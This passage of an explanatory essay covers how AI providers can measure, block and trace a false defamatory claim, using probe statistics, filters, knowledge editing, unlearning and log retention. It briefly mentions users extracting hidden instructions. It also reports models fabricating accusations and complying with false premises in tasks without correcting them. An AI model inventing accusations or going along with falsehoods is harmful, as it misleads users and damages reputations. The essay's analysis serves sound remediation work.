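*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers that 42 models gave to 30 open-ended prompts and four rewordings of each. It found the answers relatively consistent, but it measured how similar they were in overall meaning. Two 200-word answers about a roofer can be very similar even if only one contains a sentence about fraud.

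Results may also depend on how the tester reaches the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeated the same prompts in a chat product and through the API, the connection that software developers use. On a test of social bias, web search raised the inconsistency rate from 14.7% to 21.2% in the chat product and from 13.1% to 19.2% through the API. On a safety test, search raised the rate from 6.4% to 12.8% through the API but lowered it from 12.3% to 8.4% in the chat product. The overall difference between chat and API was not statistically significant. API probes are cheap and probably useful for a first look, but the final test should use the product that homeowners use.

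Testing from many cities looks less worthwhile. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* found no significant differences in overviews across five American cities. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews in Austin and Newark shared 64% of their sources, compared with 66% for two searches from the same place. Searches for something local, such as "roofers near me", are an obvious exception.

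### Simulating customers with a history

A new account has no user history, so some probes should include an invented one. For example, one simulated customer could have spent a week asking about contractor scams, and another about slate.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly without a user's history and wrongly with it. In one experiment, larger models taught facts to small models that played learners. The learners' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when their teachers had access to a user's history. Both the teachers and the learners were fairly small open models, so the figure may not apply to current commercial assistants.

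Simulated histories only approximate real ones. Wang and colleagues compared answers generated with three kinds of simulated history to answers from real users' accounts. For recommendation questions, adding random past chats produced less varied answers than the real accounts did, while adding a written profile of the user tended to produce more varied ones. A provider could calibrate its simulated customers against real accounts, but outsiders generally cannot.

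Even a good set of probes tests only the current system, and only with questions that somebody thought of. The provider's logs would show what homeowners asked, what the assistant had stored about them, and what it told them last month under an older model. Probes can be used to estimate how many people received the claim, but finding those people requires searching the logs.

### What twelve hits in 400 mean

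Suppose the provider runs 400 probes about the roofing firm and 12 answers contain the claim. The recurrence rate is 12/400, or 3%. Because another 400 probes would give a somewhat different count, the provider should also report a range. Wilson's method, a standard formula that works well for rare events, gives a 95% range of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the provider repeated the 400 probes many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate.

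To turn the rate into a number of people, the provider needs to know how many conversations are relevant. In the earlier example, 400 people a month looked up the firm by name, and at 3% only 12 of them would get the claim. But the assistant may also mention the firm when people ask it to recommend or compare roofers. Suppose these conversations bring the monthly total to 50,000. If each conversation involves a different person, an estimated 1,500 people a month would get the claim, with a range of roughly 850 to 2,600.

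The range allows for chance but not for a badly chosen set of questions. Suppose 300 of the probes were neutral and produced 3 hits (1%), while 100 were leading and produced 9 (9%). If only 5% of real conversations contain a leading question, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 9%, or 1.4%, which means about 700 recipients a month instead of 1,500. The provider should therefore publish the rate for each type of question and weight those rates by how often each type appears in its logs.

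### What no hits mean

The provider then makes a fix and runs 300 new probes, and none of the answers contains the claim. The fix clearly had some effect, because at the old rate of 3% the chance of 300 answers without the claim was about 1 in 10,000. But the claim may still be appearing in some users' answers.

If the true rate is p, the chance that one answer is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

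(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, the rate could still be about 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 500 recipients a month. The provider needs about 3,000 clean answers to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, or 50 recipients a month. The firm's owner would need 50 hours to do this by hand at one question a minute. A provider can automate it at little cost, so it makes sense to require the provider to run the test and let outsiders check a sample.

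The rule of three assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated runs of one question are not independent evidence about other questions. Suppose 3% of wordings always trigger the claim and the other 97% never do. A tester who picks one wording at random and runs it 300 times has a 97% chance of getting 300 answers without the claim. Using the rule, the tester would conclude that the rate is no more than 1%, when it is 3%.

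Real systems are less extreme, but some questions get very similar answers each time. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes a test that gave DeepSeek, a Chinese model, the same 44-question prompt about the same research paper eight times. The similarity between runs averaged 0.664, where 1 is the closest possible match, but it was 0.921 for factual questions such as the paper's publication details. Repeating a question adds little information when the answers are nearly identical.

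Under a formula from survey statistics, if a tester runs each wording m times, n answers are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here ρ measures how closely the results for one wording agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With 30 wordings, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 answers are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If none contains the false claim, the test rules out only rates above roughly 5.5%. Running 300 different wordings once each would be far more informative.

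The provider should also spread the test over several weeks, because probes on one day may all draw on the same search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) made 17,867 comparisons of the same query on different dates. In 95.92% of them, the two dates matched on whether an overview appeared. In the rest, an overview appeared on only one date, which could make a fix look successful when Google had simply not shown an overview.

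### When software does the counting

Reading 3,000 answers about a roofer would be tedious, so the provider would probably have another model, a grader, decide which ones contain the claim. Graders make mistakes. They may wrongly flag a denial or an answer about a different firm, and they may miss an unusual paraphrase or an insinuation in another language.

When the claim is rare, false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. Suppose 3 of 3,000 answers (0.1%) contain the claim, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 30 false alarms, and the claim would appear eleven times as common as it is. A person can fix this by reading the 33 or so flagged answers, which takes less than an hour.

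Missed cases are harder to find because they sit among thousands of unflagged answers. The provider can estimate how many the grader misses by writing, say, 200 answers that express the claim in different ways and mixing them in with the real ones. If the grader catches 180, it misses about 10%, so 3,000 real answers with none flagged count as only about 2,700. The upper limit on the claim's rate then rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, which hardly matters. A grader that caught only half would double the limit to 0.2%, or 100 recipients a month. The planted answers need to be at least as varied as real ones, or the test will overstate the share of cases the grader catches.

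Faghih and colleagues provide the closest available evidence of accuracy on this task. They used an automated judge and a second filter to check that reworded questions kept their meaning, and human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92–98% of cases. Recognising a claim inside a long answer may be harder, so an error rate of a few percent seems a reasonable starting assumption.

The provider should ask the grader only whether the answer contains the claim, not whether the claim is true. A grader trained on the same false forum post as the assistant might classify the fine as genuine and pass every answer that mentions it.

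## Stopping the system from making the claim again

Suppose the provider has confirmed that about 3% of its assistant's answers about the roofing firm mention a fine that no court imposed. The fastest ways to stop this are crude, and the more precise ones are slow or unreliable. So it makes sense for the provider to block the claim on the day it confirms the complaint and look for a better fix afterwards.

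### Withdrawing the product

The bluntest remedy is to switch the system off, which can be done within hours. On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a letter to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation by a state trooper who does not exist and supplied bogus links, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Accuses Model of Fabricating Rape Claims*. Within hours of the letter, Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*.

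Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which was not its purpose. Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

The withdrawal stopped Gemma from making the false claim on one website, but it also ended every other use of Gemma there. The model was unchanged, so anyone with a downloaded copy could presumably still get the same story. Most people also lack a senator's power to get a product withdrawn. When the Munich publishers first complained to Google, they got a link to an online form. Withdrawal is realistic mainly for side products, such as Apple's news summaries.

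### Filters and the names ChatGPT would not write

An output filter is a check outside the model that blocks or replaces answers matching a rule. A provider can add one within hours, and the simplest kind looks for a name.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed when they asked it to write "David Mayer". It displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, as Cuthbertson (2024) described in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*. Willison (2024) lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

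Several of the men whose names ChatGPT blocked had complained about it. It had falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and it had invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, a law professor. Scorza had posted that he had asked for his data to be removed under the GDPR, although ZME Science cautions that nobody had confirmed this was why his name was blocked. Users never worked out which David Mayer the filter was meant for. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

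404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* found that typing one of the filtered names at any point in a conversation ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended it, which suggests that the filter checked answers as well as questions.

The filter did not distinguish between the hundreds or thousands of people called David Mayer. According to an Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2024), a teacher with a David Mayer in class could not have ChatGPT sort the class list, and anyone could keep ChatGPT from reading a web page by putting one of the names on it. The filter also blocked legitimate questions about the men themselves, so a student could not ask about Turley's legal writing or a voter about Hood's record as mayor.

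According to Willison, the filter affected only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, not the API, so an app that another company had built on the same model could have kept repeating the claims.

A better filter would block answers that contain the claim, rather than every answer that contains the name. In the earlier example, 50,000 conversations a month involve the roofing firm, and 1,500 of the answers mention the fine. Blocking the firm's name would stop those 1,500 answers but also the other 48,500, and the firm would vanish from every recommendation. Suppose a second model checks each answer for the claim, catching 90% of the answers that contain it and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. About 150 false answers would get through, and 485 good ones would be blocked. The provider could reduce the harm from blocking good answers by having the assistant write a new answer whenever the filter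 blocks one, instead of showing an error message. This won't help much with a question that triggers the claim nearly every time.

Checking for a claim also takes longer than checking for a name. Chatbots usually display an answer while generating it, so the provider has to hold the answer back until the filter has checked it, or cut it off partway if the filter finds the claim.

A claim filter's failures are harder to notice than a name filter's. When a name filter goes wrong, thousands of users see an error message and complain. When a claim filter misses an unusual paraphrase of the accusation, the homeowner who reads it has no reason to suspect that a filter should have caught it.

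### Standing instructions

The provider can also add a line to the hidden instructions that the model receives with every conversation, such as "Do not state or imply that a court has fined this firm." This takes minutes and, unlike a filter, can let the model give a normal answer that leaves out the accusation.

Adding an instruction to the model's prompt for each person or firm doesn't scale. If 10,000 of them each needed a 40-token instruction, the model would have to process 400,000 extra tokens before answering even an unrelated question. The provider would have to attach each instruction only to conversations that mention its subject, and would need a reliable way to recognise misspelled or shortened names.

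The instruction also contains the accusation. Users regularly get chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, and a homeowner who saw this one might well conclude that the provider was hiding something. A neutral version would be safer, such as "Mention legal proceedings against this firm only if a court record or news report supports them." It would also cover invented proceedings other than the fine, such as a bankruptcy.

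Models do not always follow instructions, and instructions can conflict. Many companies that build products on a model tell it to stick to the task and not volunteer comments, which may discourage it from making a correction that another instruction asks for.

### Changing what the search finds

If the assistant took the claim from a web page, the provider can exclude that page from the results it passes to the model. This could take from minutes to a few days, depending on how the search system stores its pages. Excluding the satirical Facebook post would have dealt with the false overview about Jake Paul. The page and any copies stay on the web, and the claim will come back if the search finds a copy. Excluding a page also hides whatever else is on it, so the provider should be surer that the claim is false before excluding a local newspaper's article than before excluding an anonymous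 post.

Adding a reliable page is gentler but may not be enough while the bad page remains. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) gave a small open model three conflicting documents for every question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The model answered correctly only 59% of the time. This was a stress test, since real searches rarely return such an even split. Larger models also probably judge sources better. But a homeowner's search for a small roofer might well return one accurate page and one old forum post.

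Corrections given as text work much better when nothing contradicts them. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared methods of correcting a model's facts. One simple method stored the corrections as text outside the model and looked up the relevant ones for each question, without changing the model's weights. On one model, it answered 90% of the questions about corrected facts correctly, and 90% again when the researchers reworded them. It outperformed every method that changed the weights.

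The lookup method got only 45% of questions right when they required the model to apply a corrected fact. An assistant might therefore say correctly that no court has fined the firm, but still advise a housing association to reject the firm's bid because of its record. The lookup also made answers slower.

If the assistant has confused two firms, the provider can add a note that separates them, like the warning in Google's later overviews about the Munich publishers. A note that the roofer in Leeds is not the roofer of the same name that a court in Hull fined would clear up the confusion for most readers. But it would also tell people about the fine who had never heard of it, and link the innocent firm to the guilty one in every answer. Ashley MacIsaac would presumably prefer an overview that describes him as a fiddler to one that begins by saying he is not a sex offender. It would be better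 to tag pages with a company registration number or address, so that the system never merges the two firms and the answer needs no note.

None of this helps when the assistant answers without searching, although a tool that forces a search, like OpenAI's, narrows that gap.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a small part of the model's weights to alter one fact. In principle, it would remove a claim the model learned in training.

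Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first had to find where a model processes a fact. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and represents it as a long list of numbers, a vector, which every layer updates. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. To see which of these matter for a fact, they ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the model three times:

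1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one vector back to its clean value. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again, that vector carries information the model needs.

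They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contribution recovered up to 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name.

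ROME treats one of the weight matrices in such a layer as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject's name into a vector called a key, and multiplying the matrix by the key gives another vector, the value, which holds what the model recalls about the subject. The edit changes the matrix so that the same key gives a new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
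- k is the subject's key. ROME averages it over 50 short random lead-in texts, so that it doesn't depend on one particular sentence.
- v is the new value. An optimisation procedure searches for a vector that makes the model give the desired answer while changing its general idea of the subject as little as possible.
- Wk is what the layer recalls now, so v − Wk is the change the edit has to make.
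- C records which directions the keys in ordinary text tend to point in, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from directions that many other facts use.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column Λ by that row gives a full matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, which is why mathematicians call the update rank-one.

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, because the term (C⁻¹k)ᵀk cancels, so the edit works. For another subject with key j, the output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀj, which is small if the two keys are dissimilar. Two firms with similar names may have quite similar keys, so correcting a claim about one could also change the model's answers about the other.

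On a standard test, ROME got GPT-2 XL to give the new answer to the edited question 99.8% of the time. But each edit disturbs the matrix a little, and the disturbances add up.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with *AlphaEdit*. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and find the directions that those keys leave unused, known as the null space. A second matrix, P, strips out of any proposed change Δ everything that lies outside those directions, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then treats the protected facts exactly as before:

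(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited facts and 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 64.4% and 61.4% for ROME. The protection is less complete than the equation implies, because almost no direction is wholly unused and the method also counts those that are nearly unused. A sample of Wikipedia facts will also include few small roofers, so correcting a claim about one could still disturb what the model has learned about another.

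### How edits hold up in realistic use

These results came from lenient tests. AlphaEdit's figures count an edit as a success if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write something else. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found problems in other common tests. One of their questions is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Earlier tests would give the model the word "Horacio", check whether it continued with "Coppola", and ignore anything after that. A model could therefore pass even if it would have started with the wrong name on its own, or if it went on to contradict the right answer.

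Yang and colleagues instead let the models write their own answers and had another model grade them. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work. One method, GRACE, fell from 98.3% to 1.2% on the same questions. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate across methods was about 10%.

Newer methods have done better, but not well enough to rely on. Ren and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make a long series of edits to Llama 3.1. The model then answered 69% of the edited questions correctly and 56% of the paraphrases, but only 9% of the questions that required it to use an edited fact. ROME's scores fell to nearly zero.

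In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original experiments and largely confirmed the results, except that the edited models often produced incoherent text, perhaps because of a bug in the published code. When they continued to 5,000 edits, the success rate on Llama 3 dropped from 99% to 49%, about what guessing between two answers would score. Another model had recovered almost fully by 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. AlphaEdit hardly worked at all on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2, possibly because those models arrange their layers differently.

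Five thousand edits may not be enough. OpenAI reported 76,626 correction requests for 2024, and if even a tenth of them concerned ChatGPT's answers and each needed an edit, the company would pass 5,000 within a year. A single person can also need several edits, as Starbuck would for his 22 outputs. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for making several edits about one subject, but the method's overall score on Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

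Anand found a side effect that matters particularly for assistants that search the web. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of fine-tuning, a model scored the same as before on a standard multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy in choosing between conflicting documents about unedited facts fell from 59% to 47%. Correcting many claims this way could therefore make an assistant more likely to believe an inaccurate page about someone else.

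Outsiders can run these experiments only on open models, and most of the models tested have 14 billion weights or fewer, so the figures may not apply to the much larger commercial ones. The results are still a good reason not to use knowledge editing to handle complaints, and no major provider appears to have said that it does.

The roofing firm faces a more basic difficulty, because editing replaces one answer with another and there was no real fine to put in place of the invented one.

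### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. A common approach is to train the model a little further so that it gets worse at reproducing the unwanted material, while also training it on material it should retain. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft reported that about an hour of computing on one chip was enough to make a model seem to forget the Harry Potter books.

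*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing the influence of training data and suppressing an output, and warns that policymakers confuse the two. Even after developers remove the influence of the old forum post about the roofing firm, a model can still infer that a contractor with angry customers was fined for fraud. Suppressing the output can stop the model from mentioning the fine while leaving everything it learned from the post in place.

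Recent tests suggest that current methods mostly suppress information rather than erase it. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) includes examples in which models had learned about invented authors and then supposedly forgotten them. When the researchers reworded a question about one of these authors, models treated with four established methods still gave the forgotten name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and a model treated with a fifth still gave the surname. The researchers' own method prevented both, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it would do so. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that models can still reveal supposedly forgotten facts when a question takes several steps of reasoning. For the roofing firm, such a question might be "Which local roofers would fail a background check?"

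Unlearned material also returns easily. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models made to unlearn material with several common methods quickly regained it when trained on it again. A model retrained from the start without the material resisted best. Providers keep training their models on new web pages and, in OpenAI's case, on users' conversations by default. If one of those conversations repeats the accusation, the provider may undo its own correction.

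### Retraining and China's three-month limit

The most thorough fix for a claim learned in training is to leave its source out of the data for the next model. The firm may have to wait months for that model, and the provider has to find every copy of the forum post among billions of documents. The claim can also return when the new model launches if the team that built it didn't know about the complaint, or if someone retires the old filter.

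Removing a source does not prevent invented claims. The provider can address these in the later stages of training by teaching the model to answer "I don't know" when it has no information about a small firm. This would protect firms that have never complained, but the model would sometimes give the same answer about firms it has information about.

In April 2023, China's regulators proposed a deadline for stopping AI systems from repeating content that broke the rules. Article 15 of the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) applied whenever a provider discovered such content or a user reported it. The provider would have had to filter the content and prevent the system from generating it again "through such methods as optimization training within three months". The draft required generated content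 to be true and accurate, so the article would have covered ordinary factual errors as well as defamation.

The law firm Han Kun (2023) objected that providers might be unable to tell where the offending content came from or to retrain the model to stop producing it. Later evidence supports this objection.

The final rules took effect on 15 August 2023. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) lists the three-month deadline among the requirements that regulators removed, but the rules still mention training. Under Article 14 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping its generation and removing it, make corrections through measures "such as model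 optimization training", and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain, publish time limits for responses, and give feedback on the outcome.

The final text also replaces the demand that all output be true with a call for effective measures to improve accuracy. An error that harms nobody may not count as illegal content, but a false claim that damages someone's reputation should still count, because Article 4 forbids infringing people's reputations.

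Dropping the deadline was probably right for training, but it leaves "promptly" rather vague. A rule could set a short deadline for blocking the claim and require the provider to address its source by the next major release. That would give the firm quick relief without requiring a guarantee that nobody can give. The Chinese duty to report every case to the government is less attractive for countries where the authorities might take an interest in what people ask.

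### Passing a direct question and failing in a task

After any of these fixes, someone at the provider will ask the assistant whether a court fined the firm, and it will probably answer no. But homeowners also give assistants tasks, such as "Write a short email cancelling my contract, since the firm was fined for fraud."

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They wrote 300 false statements and gave them to eight models both alone and inside a routine task with some background, a description of the desired output and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the statements when they stood alone, but it failed to correct 259 of those 289 in a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 297 alone and failed to correct 92 of them in a task. Across the eight models, the share of statements corrected alone but not in a task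 ranged from 19% to 90%.

These figures probably overstate how often a single request goes wrong. Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten task versions of each statement, and typically needed between one and four attempts, depending on the model, before the false statement went unchallenged. The instruction against unrequested comments also makes models less likely to challenge it, although many real products include a similar instruction. Newer models may do better.

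The models did detect the errors. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues measured how unexpected the words of each false statement were to the model, and found nearly the same results with and without a task (a correlation of 0.96). With a task, however, the model's early layers gave the false statement only about 0.6 times as much attention as without one, and by the middle layers its internal state had already shifted towards doing the task. Attention returned to the statement in the later layers, apparently too late to change the response.

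To test this explanation, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when it corrected a statement and when it complied, and added that difference in a middle layer as the model answered. Qwen3.5-9B went from correcting none of the test statements to correcting 58%. A provider could use this technique without knowing in advance which claims are false, but an assistant that interrupts every email to check facts would irritate people.

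Edited models have a similar weakness. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models to choose between the old answer, the new answer and "uncertain". One model answered an open question with the new answer, "DC Universe", but picked the old one, "New Gods", from the list. Overall, the models chose the new answer much less often than their scores on ordinary tests implied. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in models that reason step by step before answering. The reasoning returned to the old fact, or the model made up an explanation to fit the new one.

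After a fix, the provider should therefore probe the system with requests for emails, summaries and comparison tables as well as with questions. At least one request should not mention the fine, such as "Compare these three roofers and note any legal problems", because the model is likely to put something in a column headed "legal problems".

The right combination of fixes depends on where the claim comes from:

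| Source of the claim | What to do at once | Lasting fix | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | Filter for the claim, and make the assistant search before answering | Leave the source out of the next model's training data. A weight edit might do for a simple fact such as a birthday | The claim returns when search is off, or with a new release |
| Invented because little information exists | Filter for the claim, and allow accusations only with a source | Train the model to admit that it has no information | A different accusation appears |
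| A bad web page | Exclude the page from search results | Ask the publisher to correct it, and add a reliable page | The claim returns from a copy of the page |
| Two people or firms confused | Add a note that separates them | Tag pages with an address or registration number | The mix-up returns under a nickname or shortened name |
| The user's own question | Delete the claim from that user's stored memory | Train the model to correct false statements during tasks | The assistant denies the claim when asked, then repeats it in an email |

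## Finding and notifying the people who received the claim

Even a fix that stops the claim from ever recurring doesn't help the homeowners who have already read that the roofing firm was fined. At a recurrence rate of 3%, about 1,500 homeowners read the claim in each month that it appeared. Dun & Bradstreet knew which five subscribers had received its report, but an AI provider has to search its logs to find these homeowners, and it has no logs for some of them.

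### What providers keep

ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has security or legal reasons to keep it. Claude's consumer versions have a similar policy, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Many people never delete their chats, so the answer about the fine may well still be in a homeowner's account a year later.

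Other homeowners are harder to trace:

| How the homeowner got the answer | What the provider has | Whom it can notify |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat in ChatGPT or Claude | The full conversation | The user |
| Chat the user has since deleted | Usually a copy for up to 30 days | The user, for a few weeks |
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days | The user, but not inside the chat |
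| Assistant used without an account | Perhaps the text, but no name or address | Probably nobody |
| Another company's app, built on the provider's API | Usually a copy for up to 30 days | Only the other company |
| The same, with zero data retention | Nothing | Nobody, unless the other company kept a log |
| Model running on the user's own computer | Nothing | Nobody |

Apps built by other companies may be the largest gap in a provider's ability to reach users. OpenAI removes API questions and answers from its logs after 30 days, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same default. If a home-improvement website runs its own assistant on one of these models, the provider can identify the website but not the homeowner, so any notice would have to go through the website.

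Anthropic and OpenAI now compete over zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the question nor the answer. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. The reason given in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic now offers some eligible customers a temporary exemption, according to its *Covered Models*. OpenAI has kept zero retention for eligible API customers, as it announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). These policies address hacking and other misuse, but they also determine whether anyone could trace who received a false claim.

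The records that providers keep longest sometimes can't be used to notify people. Anthropic, for example, may keep de-identified copies of chats for up to five years if users let it train on them. A provider could use such copies to estimate how often its assistant mentioned the fine, but not to notify the people who read about it.

A provider may also store a chat but be unable to search it easily. In May 2025, an OpenAI engineer swore in a copyright lawsuit that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of stored answers for specific content. The newspapers suing OpenAI allege that this was false (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to their motion for sanctions, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. They also allege that it had collected 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 and had searched its API logs for examples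 of copying listed in the New York Times's complaint. OpenAI replied that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

Whoever is right, the dispute suggests that searching recent logs is feasible and searching old ones is expensive. OpenAI has offered to run targeted searches on a sample of chats for text from Times articles. But copied text is easier to find than a claim that can appear in any wording.

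### When a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats

The same lawsuit is the clearest public example so far of the conflict between logging and privacy. The newspapers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of it. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge, refused to order OpenAI to keep all its chats, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the ones users had asked it to delete.

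OpenAI did not commit to doing either. Wang's *Order* (13 May 2025) then required it to "preserve and segregate" all output data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API traffic, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero retention. Consumers who had deleted their chats therefore had less protection than companies with negotiated contracts.

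OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. Some users also objected, arguing that it amounted to a "nationwide mass surveillance program" (Gizmodo, *Judge Says Requiring ChatGPT to Save Chat Logs*). Wang was not persuaded, and on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein also rejected OpenAI's challenge. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A few people may do that, but most delete chats for more ordinary reasons, such as having discussed their health or marriage.

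The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. OpenAI says the remaining data is a limited set from April to September 2025 that only a small legal and security team can open.

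The newspapers also wanted to read chats. OpenAI proposed handing over 20 million de-identified conversations, then offered only those that a keyword search linked to the newspapers' work. The National Law Review reports that Wang rejected the narrower offer because chats without any copied text were also relevant to OpenAI's defence, and that Stein upheld her decision. OpenAI's first version of the chats had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

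A good argument against keeping chats longer in case somebody needs a correction is that other people will find uses for the logs, and a court may give them access. For example, a homeowner's questions about a roofer and her divorce could become evidence in a copyright case, which she would not have expected when she asked them.

But correcting a claim requires much less than the newspapers asked for. They needed chats that had nothing to do with their articles, while the roofing firm needs only the answers that mention its fine, and doesn't need to see them. OpenAI already keeps saved chats indefinitely, so for most recipients the extra intrusion would come from searching their chats. A correction duty could let users' deletions stand, though it would then miss some people. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan conclude in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*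 that courts will accept limits by period, region or group of users if a company documents why it needs them. A correction duty could include similar limits from the start.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but not for the kind of system discussed here. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 imposes a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

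High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A bank that used a language model to assess the roofer's personal credit would therefore have to keep logs, but this would ordinarily not be required for an assistant that answers a homeowner's question about the roofer. Even for high-risk systems, the logged "events" need not include the full text of every answer.

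These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, anyone trying to trace a false claim has to rely on whatever records the provider chooses to keep.

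### Ways to keep less

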